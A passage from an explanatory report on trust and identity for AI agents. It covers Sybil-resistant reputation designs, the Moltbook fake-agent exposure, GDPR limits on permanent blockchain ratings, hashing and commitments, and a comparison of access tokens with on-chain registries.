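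Zhang, Luo and Kate tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under a rule that counted good feedback, 10,000 fakes could obtain 10,000 times as much as one. Under AgentValve, they could obtain only as much as one. The proof already guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the program works as designed.

In AgentValve, trust starts with agents called TrustRoots, which the system's operators choose and give a limited budget of trust to hand out. A new seller pays a TrustRoot a non-refundable fee and receives an equal amount of trust. A cheat that pays $20 can then take $20 from a customer, so it gains nothing. A new buyer can also make its first purchase through a TrustRoot. AgentValve solves the newcomer's problem better than Anduin does, but its guarantee depends on every TrustRoot being honest.

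### What the limit costs and what it leaves out

When a buyer already trusts a seller directly, a payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 in fees at the prices in the paper. It uses 168,741 units of gas, about three times as much as a plain transfer of digital dollars. At the higher example prices used earlier, it would cost about 51 cents. Leaving good feedback adds about a third to the cost. These fees are acceptable for a $20 manual but far too high for a one-cent request.

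The system also turns away many honest buyers while few agents are connected. Zhang, Luo and Kate built a trust graph from Ethereum transactions between 29 January and 2 August 2026. It had 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, with a median link of about $12. They tried 100 payments of at most that size, and 13 went through using routes of up to two links. With up to ten links and eight routes per payment, 50 went through, and for 44 no route could have handled the payment. In artificial graphs with six links per agent, nearly all payments went through, so the design could work in a busier market.

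An attacker can also damage the graph as a buyer. It pays an honest seller $10 and praises it, which creates a $10 link into the honest part of the graph. It then buys something through a long chain of honest agents and complains, which removes $10 of trust from every link in the chain. If routes are limited to six links, the $10 can destroy no more than $50 of trust between honest agents. On the Ethereum graph, the average damage was at most 3.6 times the payment. A malicious buyer can also reserve a route, let the deadline pass and reserve it again, which blocks honest buyers without destroying any trust. Zhang, Luo and Kate leave a solution to this second attack to future work.

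The limit caps losses at any one moment, but not the total over time. If the translation agent sells the manual to a competitor and the boiler firm never finds out, the firm gives good feedback and trusts the agent with another $20. A firm that suspects something but misses the deadline also releases the reservation. The agent can then do the same to the next customer.

The limit also counts only the payment. If the firm sends a manual with a $20 payment, and the manual is worth $300 to a competitor, AgentValve treats the transaction as a $20 risk. The firm could ask for a route with $300 of free trust first, but the contract as designed reserves only the amount the buyer pays.

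Anduin needs no change to how agents pay, and anybody could run it on public data today. AgentValve works only for payments that go through its contract, so it needs both buyers and sellers to join. Its prototype has run only on a local test blockchain.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

Both systems make fake identities expensive but don't check who anyone is. The alternative is an authority that does. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, and it works only if the authority ensures that each party gets exactly one identity. The survey adds that Douceur offered no method for ensuring this.

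Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had little protection against fake identities. Agents there post, comment and vote, and they earn a reputation score called karma. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program because the site didn't limit the rate of registration. It also couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

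A company may have good reasons to run 88 agents, so having many agents isn't fraud in itself. Most of the accounts were also inactive, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 that posted or commented, 12% of the total. Having many agents becomes a problem when a score counts 88 agents with one owner as 88 opinions.

Moltbook did ask for some proof of ownership. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) describes how owners claimed their agents through an account on X. The 17,000 owners are therefore X accounts, and fewer people may be behind them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined 18,651 owner accounts and found that 30.9% had no followers, which suggests that somebody created them to claim agents. Another 6.7% had names in a pattern typical of automatic sign-ups. Among the first 22,020 agents, 31% belonged to groups with nearly identical names, the largest with 167 members.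 Checking ownership through X is a weak defense against fake identities because a new account costs very little.

The open database was a separate failure. It exposed every agent's secret keys, so an attacker could have posted as any of them, including those with the most karma. Wiz also changed existing posts. Tying each agent to a verified person would not have protected the scores from someone with this access.

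### Checking firms or checking people

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend combining proof of personhood, a credential that each human being can get only once, with a link from every agent to the person responsible for it. Others could then see when several agents have the same responsible person. A reputation system could count fifty good ratings from fifty agents of one operator as a single opinion, instead of inferring from shared funders that the agents are connected.

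For the boiler firm, checking the company would be more useful than checking a person, because the firm would sue the company if the manual leaked. One person can own several companies, so the check doesn't strictly limit the number of fake customers. But each company takes money and paperwork to set up, which makes fifty fake customers much more expensive than fifty new addresses.

Proof of personhood limits fake identities more firmly, but it counts people, and the customers here are mostly companies. If each employee could use a personal credential to rate suppliers, a company with 200 employees would have 200 votes and a workshop with three employees would have three. People can also lend or sell their credentials. Reid and colleagues compare Sybil attacks on agents to online shopping, where teams of hired workers write fake reviews. Those workers would all pass a proof-of-personhood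 check because they are real, separate people.

Neither check measures quality. Ramji and colleagues raise this objection to identity credentials in general, and doubt that standards made for humans suit software agents. Both checks also reduce privacy, because someone has to know who is behind each agent.

The largest gap is that nobody widely issues such credentials for agents. Reid and colleagues compare the situation with website security before Let's Encrypt, a free and automatic service that made certificates almost universal. They see no equivalent for agents, and no organisation with both the standing and the money to build one. Credentials, like access tokens, are also hard to cancel, and the usual remedy, a short expiry time, works badly for long-running agents. According to the same report, no reputation system in use in August 2026 both solved the problem of easily created identities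 and rewarded people for reporting bad experiences.

A buyer can already use a trade association's list of member addresses as an identity check for `getSummary`, without waiting for a worldwide issuer, provided that the association verifies company registrations and lists each company only once. An attacker would then need to get a fake company past the association's checks before it could add a rating to the summary. The buyer would still have to watch for real members who rate each other's agents highly as a favour.

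## Can permanent records comply with data-protection law?

When a trade association publishes its members' blockchain addresses, buyers can see whose ratings to trust, but competitors can also trace each rating to the member who wrote it, for as long as the blockchain exists. This is a business risk for companies. However, some members are people who work alone, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about them, including correction and, in many cases, erasure.

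A permanent record can comply with data-protection law if nobody can trace it to a living person, or if deleting off-chain files would make tracing it impossible. The ratings in ERC-8004's registries mostly fail this test when an individual writes or receives them.

### When is a record about a person?

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable living person. It doesn't cover information about a company as such, so it usually doesn't cover the ratings of an agent that belongs to a limited company in Hamburg.

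Suppose, however, that Anna, a freelance translator, also sells her work through an agent. She has no separate company, so an average rating of 62 is information about her. She prints her payout address on her invoices, so every client can link her name to her ratings and payments.

The EU's national data-protection authorities agree on common interpretations of the law through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). According to its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), a blockchain address is personal data if someone could link it to a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The same applies to event logs and contract storage, where the registries keep their ratings.

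Task details can reveal more than the address does, as with Flanagan's traveller who needs a flight that suits a medical condition. A rating tagged `wheelchair` for a travel agent suggests something about the customer's health, and the GDPR prohibits using health data unless a specific exception applies.

The privacy risk grows when one address links several activities. Suppose a woman's personal agent rates the agents of a pharmacy, a divorce lawyer and a flat-hunting service. Each rating reveals little, but together they reveal much more about her private life. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* describes how easily an observer can link activities this way. One function in the reputation registry lists everything a given address has written about an agent. An agent's number, payout address and decentralized identifier can also link profiles that its owner meant to keep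 separate.

### What the EU Court decided about pseudonyms

A blockchain address works as a pseudonym, and the EU's highest court ruled on pseudonyms on 4 September 2025. The case followed the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms, without having told the commenters that it would. Some of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who found that the SRB had broken data-protection rules.

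The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) settled three points:

1. A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, without any further examination of its content or effects.
2. Pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in all cases. It may not be for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the person.
3. The duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation that collects the data can identify them at that time. It doesn't matter whether a later recipient can.

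The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but its definition of personal data is the same as the GDPR's.

The first point suggests that a customer's rating is the customer's personal data as well as the seller's. The second helps a scoring service that sees only addresses and can't find out who owns them, but it helps the person who publishes the rating much less. Deloitte was a single recipient, while a public blockchain's readers include the exchange that checked Anna's passport and every client with one of her invoices. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court held that a number can be personal data for the company that supplies it if the recipients can link it to a person. An anonymous address and all its old ratings also become identifiable once somebody publishes the owner's name.

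The definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, that information shouldn't count as personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The member states announced their position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees on its position. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned. Even the Commission's version would mainly help scoring services and other third parties, because Anna's clients would still know who she is.

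### Duties that assume somebody can delete

The GDPR puts its duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. Several of these duties are hard to meet on a chain like Ethereum.

| Duty | What the controller must do | Difficulty on a permissionless chain |
|---|---|---|
| Storage limitation | Delete or anonymise data once it has served its purpose | Entries last as long as the chain |
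| Accuracy | Correct wrong data | A new entry can contradict the old one but not replace it |
| Erasure and objection | Remove or anonymise data after a valid request | Nobody can remove an entry |
| Data protection by design and by default | Build in these rights from the start, and not open data to an unlimited public unless the person chooses to | Everyone can read everything |
| Transfers abroad | Keep data protected when it leaves the European Economic Area | Anyone in any country can keep a copy |

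The EDPB doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for not complying. A controller can't just set the retention period to the life of the blockchain. It has to show that it needs the data for that long, and if it can't, it must not write the data there in a form that could identify anyone. A public register of land ownership might justify permanent storage. Buyers need to see Anna's ratings, which is a good argument for publishing them but not for keeping them permanently, because nobody will need a rating of a $20 translation in thirty years.

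Consent doesn't solve the problem, because people can withdraw it, and the controller then has to delete or anonymise the data. For transfers abroad, the EDPB suggests having node operators sign standard contractual clauses before they join the network. That can't work on Ethereum, where nobody decides who joins.

The right to erasure doesn't apply to data that a controller needs for a legal claim or must keep by law. EU rules on crypto-assets and money laundering, for example, require identity and transaction data to be available for at least five years after a customer relationship ends. Freedom of expression is another exception, and a customer might rely on it to keep an honest bad review. These exceptions cover some ratings for some time, but a rater can't know in advance that one will always apply.

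### Withdrawn ratings

Suppose a client meant to give Anna 90 but typed 9. The client can call `revokeFeedback` with the rating's index number, but the contract marks the 9 as withdrawn instead of deleting it. The function that lists an agent's ratings can still show it if `includeRevoked` is set. Anna can't withdraw the rating herself, because only the address that wrote it can.

Nobody can delete the standard's on-chain links and hashes, which De Rossi and colleagues list as a security property because it protects the audit trail. Quicknode leaves withdrawn ratings out of its own score but tells users that "the history stays".

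The EDPB accepts that a later transaction cancelling an earlier one can sometimes be enough to correct an error, which could cover the mistyped 9. But the controller would have to erase a tag that mentions Anna's illness. Changing the contract to overwrite withdrawn ratings would help only a little, because the original transaction would still be in an old block. Ethereum's software has let computers discard some of the oldest blocks since 2025, but other people keep complete archives.

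### Who answers for the data?

Anna needs somebody to send her request to, and no single organisation runs a public blockchain. The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, gave an early answer in 2018. It regarded those who write data to the chain for business purposes as controllers, but not the operators who only validate transactions, because they don't decide what the data is for.

The EDPB decides case by case whether node operators are controllers. Those who only check that a transaction has the right format and that the sender can make it may not be. On public chains, however, operators who choose which transactions to include, or agree together to change the rules, may be controllers. The EDPB strongly encourages them to form a consortium or other legal entity to take on the responsibility. That seems difficult for thousands of anonymous operators around the world.

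If Anna wants to challenge a bad rating, her best target is the client who wrote it. The client decided to publish a judgment about her and chose where, which comes close to the GDPR's definition of a controller. A private client might claim the exemption for purely personal activities. The CNIL, France's data-protection authority, applied that exemption to private users in 2018, but the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that the same exemption in the law before the GDPR didn't cover publishing personal data on a website open to everyone.

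The client can only withdraw the rating, though, so Anna may have more success with the indexers and scoring services. They decide what their websites show and can remove her from their databases. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice required Google to remove certain search results about a person even though the original newspaper pages stayed online. A similar request here wouldn't delete anything from the blockchain, but most buyers would no longer find the rating.

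### Guidance from 2018 to 2026

In its 2018 guidance, the CNIL accepted that a blockchain can't work without addresses, so it treated their retention period as the life of the chain. The EDPB also recognises that addresses are essential to most blockchains, but says retention periods apply to them too.

The EDPB published its draft blockchain guidelines in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. According to El Derecho's *El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices* (2026), the consultation drew more responses than any earlier EDPB text. Hardly any of them changed the substance. In its consultation report, the EDPB (2026) says it refused to exclude all addresses from personal data whether or not they can identify someone, to exempt decentralised chains from the GDPR, or to let immutability override the GDPR. The changes were mostly clearer terms and footnotes.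 One addition mentions zero-knowledge proofs as a possible way to reduce risks once they have been carefully tested. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, also finds very few changes.

Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani argued in the consultation that the EDPB's draft was disconnected from how blockchains operate. They especially objected to the idea that erasure might require deleting a whole blockchain. The final text keeps that idea for systems whose designers didn't plan for deletion. No controller can delete Ethereum, so the passage makes more sense as a warning not to put personal data there, which is also the EDPB's main advice.

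The guidelines aren't law, and a court could disagree with them. But the authorities that enforce the GDPR wrote them together, and a serious breach of the regulation can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

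If one purchasing agent passes over Anna because of her score, she loses $20, which is hardly a serious effect. But if most purchasing agents used the same scoring service and their operators rejected everyone below 80, a score of 79 could cost her most of her income, and the service would be much like SCHUFA. It would need her explicit consent, a law that allows the scoring, or a contract that makes it necessary. With consent or a contract, it would also have to let her reach a human and contest the result.

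With the plain average from `getSummary`, the buyer would be the more likely decision-maker, because each buyer picks the raters. A payment contract that automatically refuses low-rated sellers could also fall under the rule. The EDPB wants people to be able to contest such a decision even after the contract has run, so the contract's designers would need to build in a way for someone to compensate Anna or reverse the result. The rule covers only people, so it doesn't protect the translation company.

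### Guessing what is behind a hash

A common remedy is to keep personal data off-chain and publish only its hash. Nobody can calculate a hash backwards, but anyone can hash a list of guesses and see which one matches. A ten-digit phone number has only ten billion possible values. A computer that tests a billion per second needs

10,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10 seconds

to try them all, and on average it finds the right one after five. The hash of a whole boiler manual is safe because nobody can list every possible manual.

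The reports behind ratings can be almost as easy to guess as a phone number. Suppose all customers of a travel agent use software that fills in the same template. The blockchain already shows the agent, the rater, the score and the day. If the only unknowns are a diagnosis from a list of 70,000 codes and the second when the software wrote the report, there are

70,000 × 86,400 ≈ 6 billion

combinations. A long report takes more time to hash than a phone number, but a patient attacker would still finish within minutes.

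The translation company's log has the same weakness if an entry is just a job number and a price. A customer who receives another job's hash as part of a proof can try every price up to $1,000 in a millionth of a second. The company should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

### Secrets that someone can destroy

A salt is a random number hashed together with the data, such as a phone number. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values for each phone number, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. A keyed hash works similarly but uses one secret key for many entries. The EDPB still treats the hash as personal data while the original data and the secret salt or key exist. Once the controller deletes them, nobody should be able to link the hash to the person, provided the secret never leaked and the algorithm stays secure.

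A cryptographic commitment can go further. In a toy version, a customer gives between zero and four stars and picks a secret number. The customer multiplies 3 to the power of the stars by 4 to the power of the secret, divides by 11 and publishes only the remainder. Suppose the remainder is 4:

| Stars | Secret number | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3⁰ × 4¹ = 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3¹ × 4² = 48 | 4 |
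| 2 | 3 | 3² × 4³ = 576 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3³ × 4⁴ = 6,912 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3⁴ × 4⁰ = 81 | 4 |

Every possible rating has a secret that produces 4, so the 4 reveals nothing about the rating, however powerful the attacker's computer is. If the customer later reveals the rating and the secret, anyone can check that they produce 4. In the toy version, the customer could cheat by revealing a different row. Real systems use numbers so large that finding another row is infeasible. After the customer deletes the rating and the secret, the number on the blockchain is useless to everyone.

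Destroying the key to encrypted on-chain data is weaker than deleting the data, because an encrypted copy stays public. Someone may have copied the key, and future computers may break the encryption. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) warns that even perfect encryption will become outdated if the blockchain lasts indefinitely.

The guidance is less consistent about hashes. In one place it accepts keyed hashes to prove that off-chain data exists, but elsewhere it advises against recording hashed personal data at all. A cautious company would therefore choose cryptographic commitments.

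All these methods require everyone who received the secret to delete it, and the controller can't check that they did. Deletion also destroys the evidence for any later dispute, so Anna's client could keep the report and its salt until the deadline for legal claims has passed and then delete them.

### The address remains

Salts and commitments don't hide the rater's address, which is part of every rating. Customers could use a new address for each rating, but a buyer who trusts only certain raters then wouldn't recognise those raters, and anyone could still trace the money used for fees back to a common source.

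*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* tries to solve this with zero-knowledge proofs. A customer would prove that it holds a credential for a real transaction and hasn't already rated the agent, without revealing its address. The blockchain would receive only a one-time code to prevent double voting and a combined hash of the ratings. The proposal would address much of the EDPB's concern if it worked as intended, but it is still a draft with open problems. The credential issuer could keep a list of recipients. A proof can also help identify an agent by leaving too few candidates. If a policy admits one agent in five by audit score, one in ten by location and one in ten by skill, and these traits are unrelated, only about two of 1,000 agents pass all three tests.

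### Ledgers that someone can edit

The toy commitment also shows how an editable ledger can work. Its two base numbers are related, because dividing 3⁴ by 11 leaves a remainder of 4, and anyone who knows this can calculate every row of the table directly. In 2017 Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues proposed giving an administrator a secret of this kind for a whole blockchain. The administrator could replace a two-star rating with a blank and adjust the secret number so that the block's hash stayed the same and later blocks still linked to it.

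If an administrator can edit the ledger, records can be erased from it, although people who saved the old version would still have it. But the administrator could also change a two-star rating to four stars, and readers of the new version couldn't tell. They would have to trust the administrator, or a group that must act together to make edits, much as they would trust the keeper of an ordinary database.

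Ethereum has no such administrator. Its community once agreed to override the chain's history, after a thief took millions of dollars' worth of ether from an investment fund in 2016, but nobody would organise anything similar for Anna's rating. The 2016 change returned the money but left the theft in the old blocks, and some operators rejected it and continued the original chain as Ethereum Classic.

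The EDPB therefore recommends permissioned blockchains, where an authority or a group decides who may take part. The members can sign contracts that name a controller, set deletion dates and cover transfers abroad. In its consultation report, the EDPB defends this preference by saying that such chains make it easier to allocate responsibility. A group of European trade associations could run one for ratings. But an outside agent would need their permission to join, so the system would no longer offer trust between parties with no prior relationship, which is what ERC-8004 was designed for.

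### Tokens and ordinary logs

Access tokens contain personal data too. The purchasing agent's token names employee 4821, but it expires after five minutes, and only the systems involved get a copy. OpenID Connect also lets a login server give each service a different identifier for the same person, so two services can't match their records by comparing identifiers. The login server can still see which services the person uses.

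The longer-lasting record is in the logs. The boiler firm's document store may record that the glossary agent opened the safety chapter for employee 4821 at 12:03. The firm is clearly the controller of that log, and it can show the employee the entry, correct it, and delete it automatically after 90 days. If the firm hashes each entry with a salt, it can delete one entry and its salt while the remaining entries stay verifiable.

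The firm may not delete the data even though it can. It may forget its backups or keep everything in case it becomes useful, and an employee has no easy way to check. But when the firm does comply, the data is gone. Nobody can promise that for a rating on Ethereum.

### A contrast with California

American law is more permissive about public records. California's Consumer Privacy Act applies only to businesses above certain sizes or those that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Its right to deletion covers data that a business collected from the person, and its definition of personal information excludes information that the person has lawfully made public. If Anna lived in California and rated other agents from an address that she had linked to her name, a scoring service could argue that she had published those ratings herself and refuse to delete them.

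The GDPR has no general exception of this kind. It also covers businesses outside the EU that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. A Californian service that scores freelancers in Hamburg would probably have to follow it and remove Anna from its website if she had a valid claim.

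## How do tokens and on-chain records compare in use, and can they be combined?

A firm choosing between tokens and a registry will want to know whether it can delete old records, how long a check takes, what the check costs and what happens when someone loses a key. People who write token standards and people who build registries disagree about the main problem, and both have a good argument.

### The argument for existing standards

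At an IETF meeting in March 2026, Kasselman and colleagues argued for adding to the existing identity standards only where a piece is missing.

The best evidence for this view is the mistakes companies make with agents. *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists familiar ones. People share their passwords with agents. Developers leave long-lived keys in configuration files and logs. Agents get far more access than they need, and they ask for approval so often that users click "allow" without reading. A public registry wouldn't have prevented any of these mistakes, but separate identities for agents, short-lived tokens and narrow scopes would have prevented many of them. Companies can already buy products that provide these controls.

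The post concedes that consumers' agents are a harder case, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. A reader from the security company Hushmesh objected more broadly that an agent is only as trustworthy as the company that runs it, including its staff, servers and key storage, and that a firm dealing with agents from five companies has to rely on all five.

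### The argument for a public record

Zhu and colleagues start from an open market, where agents may not share a login provider, a reputation system or a way of settling payments. In practice, a large platform often provides all three. Suppose the translation agent has earned 500 good ratings on a marketplace that takes 10% of each sale. If the marketplace raises its share to 30%, the translator loses another $4 on every $20 job, but if it leaves, it has to start again without its ratings. If the ratings were in a public registry, it could leave and keep them.

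A platform can also apply its rules unfairly. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, argues that whoever runs a closed marketplace decides who gets in and can do so in secret. A translator that the marketplace removes can't check whether its competitors had to meet the same standard.

Some transactions hardly require two strangers to trust each other. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) notes that software can already trade on decentralised finance (DeFi) services, which smart contracts run, while a bank would first have to open an account, check the customer's identity and settle who is liable. If two agents swap one digital currency for another, a contract can make sure that either both transfers happen or neither does. Gong adds that this doesn't make DeFi safer. It also doesn't help when one agent buys a translation from another, because a contract can't judge the translation.

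The argument for registries is about who controls the record, so it doesn't depend on whether current ratings are any good. But today's registries are also subject to some central control. Coinbase runs the computer that puts transactions in order on Base, and the chain stopped for about half an hour in August 2025 when that system failed. De Rossi and colleagues' registries use upgradeable contracts, so whoever holds the upgrade key can change the rules. Kroehl acknowledges that his own company runs the registry behind his system.

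### Side by side

The table compares an ordinary access token with an entry in De Rossi and colleagues' registries.

| | Access token | Registry entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time to verify | Less than a thousandth of a second, once the recipient has the issuer's key | A fraction of a second to read. On Ethereum, a new entry takes seconds to appear and 13 to 19 minutes to become final |
| Cost per interaction | Practically nothing | Free to read, and about 0.3 to 6 cents to leave a rating in early 2026 |
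| Revocation | When the token expires, or sooner for recipients that subscribe to alerts | The owner can change the entry, and all readers can see the change within seconds |
| Lost key | The operator issues a new one | Nobody can update the entry unless the owner arranged a backup |
| Excluding a bad actor | Any issuer or recipient can block it, but others don't find out | Nobody can remove it, but buyers and catalogues can ignore it |
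| Dependence on one company | The issuer, and often the firm that supplies its login server | Little on Ethereum, more on Base |
| Information about conduct | None | Ratings, most of them from raters whose independence is doubtful |

The speed figures come from different machines and tasks, and no published test seems to compare both methods on the same task. SpruceID, a company that sells digital-credential software, asked NIST to run a related comparison of OAuth delegation and portable credentials.

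Checking a JWT mostly means checking one signature. On an ordinary server processor, the speed test built into the cryptography library OpenSSL gives about 20 to 100 millionths of a second, depending on the type of signature. At 100 millionths, a million checks take one processor core

1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 seconds.

A recipient needs the issuer's public key to verify a token. The first time, it has to fetch the key over the internet, which takes about as long as reading an on-chain registry entry from a remote computer, typically tens to hundreds of milliseconds. It can store the key or the entry for later use.

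Writing to a blockchain is much slower. Ethereum has added a block every 12 seconds since 2022, so a new rating usually appears within half a minute if its fee is high enough. It takes longer until the network guarantees that it won't replace the block. Ethereum groups blocks into epochs of 32, which last 6.4 minutes, and a block normally becomes final two epochs after its own epoch ends. A rating in the last block of an epoch waits

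2 × 6.4 = 12.8 minutes,

and one in the first block waits almost a full epoch longer, about 19 minutes. Base adds a block every two seconds, but those blocks become final only after Ethereum has finalised the data that Base sends it.

Speed matters little for the boiler manual, because the translation takes longer than either check and nobody is harmed if a rating becomes final 15 minutes late. It matters for agents that make thousands of requests a minute, and for sellers that hand over something valuable as soon as they see a payment.

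A registry handles revocation better than tokens do when the parties are strangers. If the translation company shuts down its agent, it can clear the link in the registry entry, and any buyer who checks the entry will see the change. A token's issuer can alert only recipients that have signed up for alerts. But only the agent's owner can revoke the entry this way, so a customer who discovers fraud can leave a bad rating but can't switch the agent off.

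Losing a key is much worse on a blockchain. A company's administrator can replace an agent's OAuth credentials in minutes, while an ordinary Ethereum account is lost with its key, along with control over all the ratings attached to it. The owner can reduce the risk by putting the entry in a smart-contract account that requires two of three keys. If each key has a 2% chance of being lost in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least two is

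3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12%. Three keys in the same office safe wouldn't be independent, though.

Both systems also have central points that attackers can target. In autumn 2023, intruders broke into the customer-support system of Okta, a large login provider. They stole files containing session tokens and used some of the tokens to take over customers' sessions.

### Two agents inside one company

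Tokens are clearly the better choice when the purchasing agent asks the firm's own glossary agent for technical terms. The firm runs both agents and the authorization server, so it can cut off either agent at any time. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, in which one organisation directly controls the whole system.

A public registry would give the firm no new information, and it would show competitors which agents the firm runs and when it uses them. If the two agents exchanged a million requests a day and wrote a rating for each one, the ratings would cost about $2,700 a day at the median fee measured on Base. The firm could publish a single hash of its log instead, but it would need to only if an outsider, such as an auditor, had reason to suspect the firm of rewriting the log.

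### Two firms under contract

Suppose the boiler firm hires the translation company for all its manuals. The two sign a contract, exchange public keys and use the identity chaining described by Schwenkschuster and colleagues. If a manual leaks, the boiler firm knows whom to sue. It can judge the translation company by its own records of the company's finished jobs.

Separate arrangements become laborious when many firms deal with one another. If every pair needs its own arrangement, ten firms need 10 × 9 / 2 = 45, and 100 firms need 4,950. With a common list, 100 firms need only 100 registrations. A trade association can keep the list using OpenID Federation, so it doesn't have to be on a blockchain.

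A blockchain is more attractive if the members don't want any one of them to keep the list. Kroehl has this situation in mind, a group of equal firms that don't trust each other but have agreed on common rules for admission. His proposal, the Combined Evidence Protocol, would let any member recompute from public data whether five conditions hold:

1. Enough time has passed since the group fixed its thresholds, so members could object.
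2. Enough separate firms take part.
3. These firms belong to enough independent clusters.
4. No single firm has too large a share of the votes.
5. No single cluster has too large a share.

An attacker with 1,000 fake firms could easily meet the second condition, but the fakes would probably all be in one cluster and fail the fifth. Kroehl's identity system has been running since March 2026, but he describes this part only as a design, with details on a roadmap. The design also depends on sorting firms into clusters correctly, which is difficult, as the first-funder method showed.

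### The $20 job with an unknown agent

Neither technology is enough here. A token from the translation company's server doesn't help until the boiler firm has a reason to trust the company, and the registry's ratings probably don't come from customers the firm knows.

The firm can still use some of what each offers. The website's certificate shows which domain the firm is dealing with, and German law requires commercial websites to state who operates them, though a fraudster could copy those details from another company. The registry is useful if the firm recognises even two or three of the raters. The firm could then put the payment in escrow and withhold the chapters that would help a competitor. Somebody would still have to check the safety chapter, and that check may cost more than the translation.

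Much less checking is reasonable for a restaurant menu. Kroehl cites a marketplace where 69,000 software agents had made 165 million transactions, worth $50 million in total, without a shared trust system. The average transaction was about 30 cents, which most buyers can afford to lose.

### Six kinds of trust

The three cases need different kinds of evidence. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) sorts the evidence into six models and compares how protocols use them. The examples in the last column apply these models to the boiler firm's case.

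| Model | What the buyer relies on | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has checked it | A registration file |
| Brief | A credential signed by somebody else | The issuer may be careless, or the credential out of date | An access token |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent did | Often expensive, and the task must be checkable | Attestation by secure hardware |
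| Stake | Money the agent would forfeit | Somebody has to detect the misconduct | A $200 deposit |
| Reputation | Ratings of past work | Fake identities, and no record for newcomers | Registry ratings |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | Tight limits make the agent less useful | A token that can read one chapter |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single model is enough. They recommend proof and stake for actions that could do serious harm, and credentials and reputation to help choose between agents. They say De Rossi and colleagues' standard provides proof and stake because it includes a validation registry. That registry wasn't yet running on a main network in spring 2026, and without it the standard offers mostly claims and ratings. Hu and Rong call approaches based only on claims and ratings "brittle". Their comparison is based on reasoning, and they didn't measure speed, cost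 or resistance to attack.

They also propose four levels of checking. Public queries need little more than the agent's own description. Small, reversible payments need signed instructions, narrow permissions and perhaps a small deposit. High-stakes actions need proofs or several independent checkers, with a deposit that matches the worst possible loss. Life-critical work needs all of these plus human approval.

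The boiler manual belongs on the second level by price, although a simple x402 payment isn't reversible and would need escrow to qualify. Its safety chapter is closer to the fourth level, because a wrong instruction about a gas valve could kill someone. An operator that sets its checks by the price of a job would check far too little here. The translation agent earns $10 a week and couldn't lock up enough money to cover an injury claim, so the firm would need insurance or an insured supplier.

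### One agent, two kinds of evidence

Tokens and registry entries do different jobs, so an agent can use both. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists A2A as a protocol for delegating tasks and De Rossi and colleagues' standard as one for deciding which agents to trust. In A2A, each agent publishes a card that describes its services and how to log in. Shortened, the translation agent's card could look like this:

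```json
{
  "name": "Hamburg Manual Translator",
  "securitySchemes": {
    "login": {
      "type": "oauth2",
      "flows": {
        "clientCredentials": {
          "tokenUrl": "https://login.translator.example/token",
          "scopes": { "jobs:submit": "Send a text for translation" }
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "capabilities": {
    "extensions": [
      {
        "uri": "https://translator.example/registry-entry",
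        "params": { "agentId": 41207, "chain": "eip155:1" }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The first part tells the purchasing agent where to get an access token. The second is an extension made up for this example, which points to the agent's entry on Ethereum. A job would go like this:

1. The purchasing agent finds entry 41207 in the registry and follows its links to the card. It checks that the card points back to 41207.
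2. It gets a token from the translation company's server that allows it to submit jobs and nothing else.
3. It sends the manual with the token and pays the $20.
4. After somebody has checked the translation, it rates entry 41207 and attaches the payment's hash.

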